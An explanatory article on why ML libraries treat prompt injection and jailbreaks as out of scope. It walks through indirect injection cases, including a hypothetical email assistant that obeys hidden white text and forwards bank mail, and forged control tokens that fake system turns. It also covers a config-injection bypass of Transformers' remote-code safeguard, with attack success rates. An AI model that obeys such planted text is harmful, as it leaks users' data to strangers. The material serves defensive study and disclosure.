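# Why machine-learning libraries treat prompt injection and jailbreaks as out of scope, and who should defend against them

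## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities: the basic concepts

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both make a large language model act against the instructions or rules its developers gave it. In a prompt injection, the model follows untrusted text as if the developer or the user had written it. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break rules its developer trained or instructed it to follow, such as a rule against explaining how to make a drug. People who find such behaviour often report it to the maintainers of the machine-learning library involved. The maintainers usually reject the report as "out of scope", arguing that the library's code worked as documented and that no patch to it would have stopped the behaviour. A report is out of scope when a policy does not accept it as a vulnerability, even if the behaviour is harmful.

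Whether the maintainers are right depends on which part of the system did what, so the parts come first.

### The parts of a system

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Developers distribute them as files, separately from any program, and they do nothing until a program runs them. A machine-learning (ML) library, such as PyTorch, is code that other people build into their products to load, run or train models, or to connect them to other software. The application is the finished product, which assembles the prompt, calls the model and uses the output. Many applications also offer the model tools, which are functions it can ask the application to run, for example to send mail or execute code. An agent is an application in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

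In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) imagines an email assistant named Marvin. Suppose Marvin's owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application combines its developer's instructions with the owner's request and fetches the messages with a tool. An ML library converts all of this into numbers and uses the model's weights to compute an output. The output may be a summary, or it may be a request to run a second tool, such as one that forwards a message. The application's code then either runs that tool or refuses.

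Several organisations usually contribute to one such product. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology depicts a typical system as a model connected by an "orchestration library" to outside applications and data sources. NIST (2025) adds that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. The company that trained Marvin's model may not know that Marvin exists, and the maintainers of the orchestration library wrote neither the instructions nor the mail.

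### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the weights again, until the answer is complete. Text can influence the answer at this stage only if it is in x₁ to xₙ. For Marvin, this sequence includes the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, the owner's request, and the text of every email the tool fetched. The expression has no separate place for instructions and no term for who wrote each token.

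Developers try to make up for this by dividing the sequence into roles (system, user, the model's own replies, tool output) and putting a marker at the start of each stretch. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else, and any authority they have comes from training.

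In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much effect that training has. They built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations at a token to estimate which role the model associates with it. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied a probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, and with all markers removed they scored 83%. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The scores depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on their labels.

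That result came from one conversation with one fairly small open-weight model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

Current models do ignore many planted instructions. In one of the study's experiments, all but one of the models resisted a standard injection in at least 98% of trials. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is mostly because the models recognize patterns from similar attacks in their training. They note that human testers routinely get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a high score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

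### Who attacks, who suffers and which rule breaks

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was told to translate a text but instead obeyed an instruction inside it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with an older attack on databases. He has since stressed that he did not discover the flaw.

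In these early examples the attacker typed straight into the application. This is direct prompt injection, in which a user supplies text that overrides the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form a few months later in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that everyone had assumed the attacker was the user, but that when an application retrieves documents, someone else can plant text for it to read. The attacker can put the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, leave it in a code repository, or get it into a snippet that the victim copies and pastes. In one test, the researchers added instructions to a web page that a human reader could not see, and the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the open page, followed them. They argued that letting a model process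 retrieved text is comparable to executing arbitrary code.

Greshake and colleagues record that "jailbreaking" entered common use at about the same time, when people found soon after ChatGPT's release that they could use prompts to get around its content restrictions. The user is again the attacker, but the target is a restriction on the model's behaviour, and the attack doesn't require text from a second party.

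| | Who supplies the text | Who usually suffers | Which rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user of the application | The application's developer or operator | The developer's instructions for that application |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who can alter something the system reads | Often the user | Outside content may inform the model but not command it |
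| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation, or the model developer's reputation | A restriction on what the model may produce or do |

The last column matters most to anyone who has to judge a report. NIST sorts attackers' aims under availability, integrity and privacy, the traditional concerns of computer security. It adds a category for generative AI alone, "misuse enablement", which means circumventing the restrictions that a system's owner placed on its use. Indirect injection can serve all the traditional aims: a planted email can make an assistant useless, falsify its summaries or leak its owner's mail. The typical jailbreak belongs in the added category because the model produces something its developer wanted it to withhold, but no data leaks and no service stops.

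People can disagree about what a developer's rule prohibits. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. The company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. According to its statement, which Willison reproduced that day, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the government's report and thought the model had worked as intended. Anthropic stood to benefit from that interpretation, but Moussouris said the company was not paying her. Whether or not she was right, a patch to a library could not have resolved the disagreement.

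Sources use these terms less consistently than the table does. Willison (2024), whose wording is quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, separates the two. In his definitions, prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. If nothing is joined, the attack is not prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from a software security non-profit, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST's earlier edition did much the same, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. NIST's 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", which also covers direct prompt injection.

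The meaning of "prompt injection" has changed even within one agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In August 2023, Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* defined it as any user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way, which includes every jailbreak. By December 2025, a colleague of his was using the term for developers' practice of combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt.

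In Willison's experience, developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking ignore it, because they do not see a rude or dangerous answer from somebody else's model as their problem. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection is their problem once the model can read private data and send messages. Anyone sorting reports should therefore give little weight to a report's label and look at where the attack text came from and what it made the system do.

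Some attacks are both prompt injections and jailbreaks. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet that mentioned remote work. Willison's favourite among the attacks that followed was a tweet that got the bot to publish a threat against the president. The start-up's program had joined the tweet to its own instructions, and the model followed the tweet instead, so this was direct prompt injection. If OpenAI had a rule against its model making threats, it was also a jailbreak. The indirect version is more worrying. NIST notes that an attacker can place a jailbreak in a document that the system will retrieve, and use it to replace the system prompt with their own instructions. The user has then done nothing wrong and may be the one harmed.

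### The comparison with SQL injection

The name that Willison chose rests on a comparison with SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the old way to build a query was to glue strings together:

```python
sql = "select * from users where username = '" + username + "'"
```

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the name begins and ends. If a user enters the name O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the string early, and the database tries to read the rest of the name as SQL and returns an error. An attacker chooses the characters after the apostrophe so that they form a valid command. In Willison's example, that command deletes the table of users.

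The cure has been standard for years. The programmer sends the query and the value separately:

```python
sql = "select * from users where username = ?"
cursor.execute(sql, [username])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database treats whatever the user types as a name to look up, never as part of the command. This is called a parameterised query, and it would protect the table even against an input nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

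A simple translation service built on a language model looks like the faulty version:

```python
prompt = "Translate the following text into French:\n" + text
```

In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent of the question-mark placeholder in database queries, a way to call GPT-3 with the instruction in one parameter and the data in another. OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" parameters, but text in the input could still take over. A database keeps the command and the values apart until the query has finished. A language model's interface can also have separate fields, but if their contents end up in one sequence of tokens, the separation is gone before the model computes anything. Goodside suggested quoting the untrusted text in a strict data format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that seemed to get around it.

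Within days Willison had lost his optimism. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he updated his original post to say that parameterised prompts now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

Partial success counts for less in security than in machine-learning tasks such as translation, where a model that is right 99% of the time is good. Attackers keep trying until something works. Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks isn't enough, because bank accounts would have been emptied decades ago if protection against SQL injection had failed one time in a hundred.

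### An inherently confusable deputy

The NCSC concluded in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, worries that experienced web developers hear "injection", think of parameterised queries and assume that a similar fix exists or soon will.

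He starts with an example of indirect injection. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This resembles SQL injection and several other famous flaws in which data is executed as an instruction. Those flaws are fixed by enforcing a distinction between data and instructions that the machine already makes. A language model has no such distinction, because there is, in his phrase, "only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, training that ranks instructions above data, and markings that tell the model which part is data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

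NIST calls the lack of separate channels "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. The NCSC agrees about the cause but objects to what people infer from the comparison about how to fix prompt injection.

David C proposes the confused deputy, an older idea in computer security, in place of code injection. A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using on their behalf. For example, a printing service may have permission to read every file on a machine. If a user who cannot open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service does so because its own permissions allow it to read the file. The service can prevent this by checking whether the user is allowed to read the file.

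Marvin is in the same position when a stranger's email asks it to forward its owner's password resets, because it has permission to read and send the owner's mail that the stranger lacks. But the remedy for the printing service depends on reliably knowing who is asking, and Marvin has to rely for this on a model that sees the owner's words and the stranger's in one sequence. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He tells designers to assume that an attacker may be able to do anything the model's tools can do, to limit those tools with ordinary code, and to consider whether to use a language model at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

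David C is not quite consistent about whether the risk of prompt injection will ever go away. In most places he hedges ("may never", "a good chance"), but in the passage on confusable deputies he states flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. His argument supports the hedged version. A model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, but this does not prove that training could never produce a reliable one, and no one in this literature offers such a proof. Ye and colleagues allow for the possibility when they say that injection will remain a game of whack-a-mole unless models achieve genuine role perception.

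The weaker claim is enough for somebody who has to secure a product today. A security boundary is a limit on access or action that a system is guaranteed to enforce whatever the input. A parameterised query provides such a guarantee, but a model that nearly always ignores instructions in an email does not, even if its failures become very rare, because nobody can predict which email will be the exception.

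The NCSC presses the point because of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had defended them. The flaw became rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults. David C fears that applications built on language models will go through a similar period of attacks, but that no comparable fix will follow.

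### The vocabulary of a vulnerability report

In March 2023 researchers found an ordinary software vulnerability in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. A flaw in the code let a remote attacker read any file on the computer that hosted MLflow. The maintainers fixed it quickly and, as Martin R observes, users were safe once they had installed the new version.

That was a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in a particular product that lets someone violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness is a general type of flaw, such as command injection, that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of these types called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

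The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each accepted vulnerability a public identifier, the CVE ID, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope, for instance a company for its own products. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

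A bug bounty is a programme in which an organisation pays outsiders for reporting flaws covered by its rules. A SECURITY.md file is a document in a project's code repository where the maintainers explain how to report a vulnerability. Careful maintainers also use it to state which kinds of behaviour they will not treat as vulnerabilities.

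## Finding which layer a reported failure belongs to

Suppose Marvin's owner asks for a summary of an email from a stranger. The email contains an instruction, in a line of white text on a white background, to forward recent messages from the bank to an outside address. Marvin writes the summary and forwards the messages. A researcher hears about this and sends the email and the logs to the maintainers of the ML library that Marvin uses, under the title "Prompt injection vulnerability".

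The researcher is right that private mail leaked, but the maintainers still need to know whether their code was at fault. They can find out by following the email through the system and comparing what each component is supposed to do with what it did.

### The forwarded mail, step by step

Marvin's application fetches the email with its mail-reading tool and adds it to the list of messages so far. A chat template, a short script that comes with the model, then turns the list into one text, with that model's role markers around each message. In Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, the function `apply_chat_template` does this. According to the *Transformers documentation*, it takes a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and returns a formatted sequence. Marvin's application labelled the email as tool output and the template marked it that way,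 so the template worked correctly.

A template can't check whether a label is correct. If the application had pasted the email into the owner's request, the template would have marked it as the owner's words, and the fault would have been the application's. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, reported a fault of this kind in llama-server, the server program of the llama.cpp library. Its web page took the first message of a conversation from a link and submitted it without waiting for the user, so anyone who clicked a malicious link would have sent the attacker's text under the user's label. This is an ordinary flaw in a web page, although the title calls it prompt injection, and the page could avoid it by waiting for the user to press a button.

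Next, the tokeniser converts the text into a list of numbers, called token identifiers, and should lose nothing. Marvin's hidden line was plain English, so it became ordinary tokens like the rest of the email. The tokeniser also worked as it should, though this would be less clear if the stranger had included the template's own role markers.

An inference engine such as vLLM then runs the weights on those numbers. Its job is to compute the probabilities that the weights define and pick tokens accordingly, whichever tokens those probabilities favor. Here the weights gave a high probability to a request for the forwarding tool, and a bug-free engine would have produced the same request. The model's developer had trained it to treat tool output as information, but that training failed, so the fault at this step lies in the weights.

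The model's tool call is still only text, so a parser has to extract the tool's name and arguments. According to llama.cpp's docs, the library can do this for every model, with parsers for particular formats and a generic one for the rest. Marvin's model had output a call to the forwarding tool with an address, and the parser returned both unchanged. The parser would have had a bug if it had returned a different tool or altered the address.

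Last, the application received the request and ran the tool. This was the only step at which ordinary code could have stopped the mail from being sent out, whatever the email contained. If Marvin's settings page says that it asks before sending anything, the code has a vulnerability. If the developer made no such promise, the code worked as written and the design is unsafe. By comparison, llama-server's web page asks the user by default before it runs any tool, as Corona notes.

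The maintainers can therefore close the report as out of scope for the library and refer the researcher to Marvin's developer. The model's developer may also want the email as an example to train against.

### The restored-guarantee test

A reported failure belongs to the library only if the library's code broke a documented guarantee and a change to that code would restore it.

The condition about repair matters because maintainers can promise too much in their documentation. They might write in a README that their library's assistant will never reveal its system prompt. An attacker who extracts the prompt has broken a documented guarantee, but no change to the rendering or inference code would make the claim true, so the maintainers should correct the README.

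The condition about a guarantee matters because maintainers can nearly always write code that would have stopped one particular attack. They could make the template reject any email containing the stranger's exact sentence, but the next stranger would phrase it differently. "Restore" has to mean that the guarantee holds for every input, as it does for a parameterised query.

A practical way to apply the test is to imagine the automated check that would accompany the patch. For a real library bug, a developer can usually write the check without knowing how any model will behave. For example, it might confirm that no downloaded code runs when a given setting is off. A check for Marvin's failure would need a particular model, a collection of hostile emails and a limit on how many attacks may succeed. It would measure the model rather than the library, so a change to the model's weights could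 turn a pass into a fail.

"Documented" has to include guarantees that every operator relies on but few projects write down, such as that one user's message will not crash the server for everyone else. Ding (2025), in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, tested open-source serving software with messages containing the strings that a model reserves for its markers. In some cases the entire engine crashed, and in others only the sender lost service. Both are availability bugs, even if the model never generates any output.

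In a plain jailbreak, a user downloads a model's weights to their own laptop, runs them with llama.cpp and finds a prompt that gets instructions for making a drug. The template formatted the prompt correctly, the tokeniser encoded it correctly, and the engine computed what the weights define. No one's files leaked and no tool ran. The report fails both conditions, because the library never guaranteed that a model would refuse anything, and a change to its code could not create such a guarantee. The person the refusal is supposed to restrain controls the machine, so they could remove a filter from the library's source, go back to last month's version or load the same weights with another program.

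The instructions may still be dangerous. The people who can address them are the model's developer, who can retrain it, and anyone who offers the model as a service, who can filter its inputs and outputs. Whether the model itself should receive a CVE ID is a separate dispute, and NVIDIA has argued that it should not.

### Changing the weights and changing the library

If a trace leaves doubt about which layer failed, a maintainer can vary one component and hold the others fixed. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026), for example, tested five open-weight models on one inference engine, with a sentence added to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data. The sentence stopped nearly every injection on Gemma-4-31B and none on GPT-OSS-20B. On Llama-3.1-8B it cut the success rate of a plain-language injection to 4.1%. Training had given the models different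 weights, but the engine's code was the same throughout, so a bug in the engine could hardly explain the different results.

The reverse experiment keeps the weights and changes the library. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly several models responded to forged role markers, then repeated measurements on a second inference engine and found the same effect. A failure that persists when the same weights run on a different engine is not a bug in either engine.

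But this experiment can easily go wrong, because each model needs its own template. Hugging Face's documentation warns that models perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. If a model follows the instructions in the stranger's email under one library and ignores them under another, the maintainer should compare the token identifiers that each library sent to the model before drawing any conclusion. If they differ, the cause may well be a rendering bug. Zhan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Forged markers succeeded in 84.8% of their trials on Qwen3-8B, compared with 65.9% in an earlier study of the same benchmark, which used the model through a hosted service. The cause of the gap is uncertain because nobody outside the service can see how it tokenises text.

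One run is also not enough to test a report. The same researchers set the engine to always choose the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes still changed between identical runs, because the engine processes requests in batches and the batch affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers. An attack that fails once may therefore still work, whether a maintainer is trying to reproduce a report or a reporter is checking whether an upgrade fixed the problem.

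### Two flaws that do belong to the library

Anyone can publish a model on the Hugging Face Hub, and Transformers will download and load it. Some models include their own Python code. The `trust_remote_code` setting, which defaults to False, controls whether the library may run that code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that users take False to mean the model will load using only the library's built-in code. Companies write security policies around that setting.

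Pluto found a way past it, now known as CVE-2026-4372. A model's configuration file is supposed to contain facts such as the size of the vocabulary. Transformers copied every entry in the file, including private settings, onto an internal object. One private setting chose the code for the model's attention computation and could specify a repository on the Hub. The library would then download a Python package from that repository and import it, which ran its code without warning the user. Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the danger. The library removed the private setting when it wrote configuration files and overrode the setting's public counterpart when it read them, but it didn't remove the private setting when reading.

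This clearly passes the test, because the library guaranteed that it would not run code from a model's publisher without consent, yet it ran some. The weights were irrelevant because the damage happened before the model computed anything. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that version 5.3.0, released on 4 March, stops configuration values from reaching that code and asks for explicit consent before loading outside packages of this type.

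The patch closed one route past the safeguard. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* describes another, in the code for the LightGlue model, which Hugging Face fixed in version 5.5.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Zafran Security published three more in July 2026, in the sister library Diffusers. Bugs like these will keep appearing as long as developers have to enforce the safeguard separately on every loading path, but each one can be fixed in code.

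An official record can be imprecise about who is exposed. CVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security limits the exposure to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, because older versions lack the dangerous code path, and to machines that also have the optional kernels package. Pluto's count of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions overstates the exposure, because kernels had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto replies that the people who install kernels tend to run the valuable systems, which is plausible but doesn't justify counting the other 230 million downloads as exposed.

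A second flaw violated a smaller guarantee about the same consent check. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published it on 1 September 2026 as note VU#456290 (CVE-2026-80047). When Transformers loaded a model that came with its own text-generation code, it copied that code to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user answered no, the untrusted Python file stayed in the cache but did not run. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) calls this a violation of the "security contract" that the library's other loading paths respect by checking for consent before they fetch anything.

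The note's first revision listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and said that no patch was available. CERT/CC's fourth revision, of 24 September, lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and a fix in 5.17.0. A reader of the first revision would have wrongly concluded that version 5.10 was safe and 4.50 was vulnerable. Hugging Face's statement, which the first revision lacked, explains the change: the function did not exist before 4.52, and it asked for consent first until 4.57.0 reversed the order. Because a copy of the note may be out of date, it is worth checking the revision number and date before relying on its list of versions.

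Reading the latest revision also matters because the parties disagree about the harm. CERT/CC warns that a leftover file might execute during a later load of a trusted model. Hugging Face answers that two models cannot share a path, because each file's path includes the 40-character identifier of the exact revision it came from, and invites the reporter to demonstrate otherwise. It rates the flaw 4.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the corrected versions but gives only a score of 7.8. Hugging Face has the stronger case for now, because the higher score is based on a complete loss of confidentiality, and CERT/CC reports in its note that the consent check stopped the code from running. The test requires only that the library wrote the file too early, which nobody disputes.

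### When user text spells out control tokens

Each role marker in Marvin's prompt is a control token rather than ordinary text, and the tokeniser's vocabulary reserves an identifier for it. Zhan and colleagues suggest that these identifiers get their effect on the model from training, because they appear there only where a new turn in the conversation really begins.

The strings for an open-weight model's control tokens are public, so an attacker can write an email containing the marker that ends tool output, the marker that starts a system message, and then an instruction. If the tokeniser converts those strings into the reserved token IDs, the model receives the same boundaries that the chat template would insert, and the instruction appears in a system message instead of in the tool output.

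The same characters can reach the model as one control token or as several ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same text, so a maintainer cannot tell them apart from the logs and has to check the token IDs.

Current libraries mostly let control strings in text become real control tokens. Yang and colleagues tested the tokenisers of 256 popular chat models, and all of them converted control strings in user messages. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0 also converts these strings, whether they come from users or tools. Some hosted services reject messages that contain control strings, but someone who runs the model on their own server doesn't have that protection.

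Since August 2023, Transformers has had an option meant to prevent this, called `split_special_tokens`. The audit by Yang and colleagues found that 99.6% of the tokenisers also produced forged control tokens through `apply_chat_template`, which Willison (2024) had thought should handle the problem, though he wanted that confirmed. With `split_special_tokens` on, 56.6% of the tokenisers were still vulnerable. The option splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares "special", and many publishers do not declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. All the tokenisers from Google, Meta and OpenAI in the sample were safe with the option on, while 84.7% of Qwen's were not. This gap matters for an assistant like Marvin, because a stranger's email arrives as a tool result.

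The developers of llama.cpp took a different approach, called input marking. While the template assembles the prompt, the library records which pieces of text came from outside. A program such as llama-server can then avoid parsing control tokens in those pieces. The documentation leaves this up to the program, and a developer has to switch the marking on. If a template builds a control token from a value in the message, such as the role name, the library treats the result as outside text and the token stops working.

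A forged control token plainly meets the repair condition for a library bug. Whether it also meets the guarantee condition depends on the library's documentation. Hugging Face documents that the tokeniser never splits special tokens, so a tokeniser that converts the stranger's string is behaving as described. Even the incomplete option matches its name, if "special" means only what the configuration declares special. Llama.cpp, by contrast, lists "security against special token injection" among the features of its template engine, so forged markers that got through with the marking in use would break a guarantee.

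A maintainer of Transformers could therefore reject such a report on a strict reading, but that would be a poor defence. Because the function accepts a message's role and content as separate fields, developers are likely to assume that the content can't change the role. Only the library's maintainers can make that assumption true for everyone who uses the function. They should fix the code and document the guarantee, however they classify the report.

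### Why code can close this channel

Prompt injection in general is possible because a language model has no separate place for instructions, but forged control tokens have a different cause. Until the template joins everything into one string, the program has a record of which characters came from the template and which came from a message. That record is then discarded, so the tokeniser can identify control tokens only by their spelling. Developers can prevent the forgery by keeping the record and using it during tokenisation.

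Yang and colleagues state the guarantee precisely. Let C be the set of reserved identifiers and E(t) the identifiers that the tokeniser produces from a text t. No one can forge a control token if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write.

An ordinary tokeniser violates this even for the simplest t, the control string itself, because it looks up control strings in a table before splitting the remaining text into common fragments. The researchers' method, nameless tokenization, makes a second copy of the tokeniser with that table emptied and uses the copy for everything except the template's own markers, which the program inserts directly as numbers. The copy cannot turn any text into a reserved identifier, so nobody has to list the attacks in advance. This is the closest equivalent in a language model's interface to the question-mark placeholder in a database query. The researchers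 tested 16,415 variations on control strings. Without a defence, 27.3% of them produced a control token, compared with 5.1% with the usual option and none with the new method.

Developers often prefer to delete the dangerous strings from messages. This blocks the forgery but also removes text that legitimate messages need. If Marvin's owner were a programmer and a colleague emailed to ask about a chat template, Marvin would summarise the email without the strings the colleague was asking about. On 200 questions about blocks of control strings, the models were right 2.2% of the time after deletion, 8.5% with no defence and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. The score with no defence was low partly because a model that tries to copy the end-of-turn marker ends its turn.

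Zhan and colleagues warn against bypassing the table by calling the tokeniser's inner routine directly. That loses leading spaces, some accents and all emoji, and testing on control strings does not reveal the loss. They also found that emptying the table does not remove Kimi-K2's reserved identifiers for tools, which are in the model's ordinary vocabulary, so they built an encoder that explicitly excludes them. A program that encodes the email safely will still recreate the forged tokens if it turns the result back into text and tokenises the whole prompt again.

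### What remains after the repair

The attack's text still reaches the model after the channel is closed. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 400 cases in which a poisoned tool result contained instructions for an agent to call a harmful tool. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Injection without the model's markers | Forged markers as control tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens |
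|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 84.8 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 98.2 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 85.0 | 26.2 |

On three of the models, the repair removed most of the attack's effect. It did little for Qwen3-8B, because that model recognised the forged turn from its text alone. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures, since they ran the models with different settings, but the figures within each row can be compared fairly.

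Yang and colleagues found that the repair helped much less in one of their tests. When the system prompt only stated a task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with real control tokens and 92.8% without them. Text that only resembled a marker worked just as well. The repair helped more when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that instruction nearly stopped plain-language injections, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. The repair reduced this to 50%. On Qwen3.8-27B, it reduced the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%. The repair is most useful to developers who have other defences, because forged boundaries get around those defences.

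The repair can also backfire. Averaged over Yang's five models, it raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the instruction now stayed inside the user's turn, where the model's attention already was. Attackers can also adapt to the repair. Zhan and colleagues searched for other spellings that contain no control tokens and brought the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B back to 92.2%.

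The patch still guarantees that a stranger's email cannot produce a control token on any model in the table, including the one that obeys the email anyway. If Marvin forwards the mail even after the tokeniser is fixed, the remaining failure is one that the maintainers were right to refer to Marvin's developer.

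## Writing and reading a library's security policy on model behaviour

The maintainers who sent Marvin's report elsewhere could have saved the researcher the trouble if their SECURITY.md file had covered the case. The restored-guarantee test also depends on this file. Applying the test means checking what the library promised, and maintainers can show what it did or didn't promise only if somebody wrote it down.

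### Policies that name prompt injection and policies that don't

Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat application, has the most explicit rule. Its *LLM Output Unpredictability* rule puts prompt injections, jailbreaks and hallucinated facts out of scope when they affect only the model's output.

The llama.cpp and PyTorch projects exclude prompt injection by cross-reference. Each policy has a section of advice on using the software securely and says that none of the topics in that section count as vulnerabilities. In that section, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* recommends testing how a model behaves under prompt injection, and PyTorch's *Security Policy* recommends preparing the model against it. A reader who goes straight to the reporting instructions could easily miss the exclusion. Neither policy mentions jailbreaks, so they are excluded only by implication, because neither project promises in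 its policy that a model will refuse a request.

The Transformers policy mentions neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks. Hugging Face's *Complete security policy with mentions of remote code* warns about model files in unsafe formats, Python code that comes with a model, and tools that an agent gets from the Hub. It tells users to inspect a tool's code first, because the code will run on their machine if the agent calls the tool. This is sound advice against a malicious tool, but it wouldn't have helped Marvin's owner, because there was nothing wrong with the forwarding tool's code. The policy also has no list of exclusions, so someone with a prompt injection to report has to guess whether it is in scope.

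vLLM's *Security* is a guide for operators, and it brings up prompt injection in a warning about one tool. The tool is a code interpreter, which runs Python that the model writes. It runs the code in a container, but by default the container may be able to reach the operator's internal network, so a planted instruction could lead the model to write code that attacks other machines there. The interpreter stays off unless an operator turns it on, and vLLM suggests a stricter sandbox for production.

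The guide doesn't define a vulnerability, but the project's past flaws give some idea of what counts as one. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes two model files in vLLM that enabled remote code even when the user had explicitly refused it. vLLM's maintainers tell operators that traffic between its machines is insecure and that they must isolate the network, which seems to make any attack over that network the operator's responsibility. But vLLM also had a setting for the network address on which one feature listens. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* reports that one component ignored this setting and listened on every address, and that this became CVE-2025-47277. Maintainers can leave network isolation to operators, but the settings they provide for it still have to work.

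The table compares the policies of llama.cpp (as of March 2026), Transformers (July 2025), Open WebUI (November 2026), vLLM (September 2026) and PyTorch (version 2.6.0).

| Project | Accepted | Excluded | Reason given | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Flaws in the core code and most of the server, with a working demonstration | Prompt injection and other topics in the advice section; the web page; server crashes; experimental or private-use features | Volunteers run the project; some features are for private use only | Sandboxing, input checks, tests for prompt injection |
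| Hugging Face (Transformers) | Vulnerabilities in general, through a private bounty programme | Nothing by name | None for exclusions; other people's files carry risks | Safe file formats, reading remote code and tools before use |
| Open WebUI | Flaws in its own code or controls, even if a model triggers them | Reports whose whole impact is model output or misuse of a permitted tool | No patch to the application could prevent it | Filters, confirmation prompts, deciding who may create tools |
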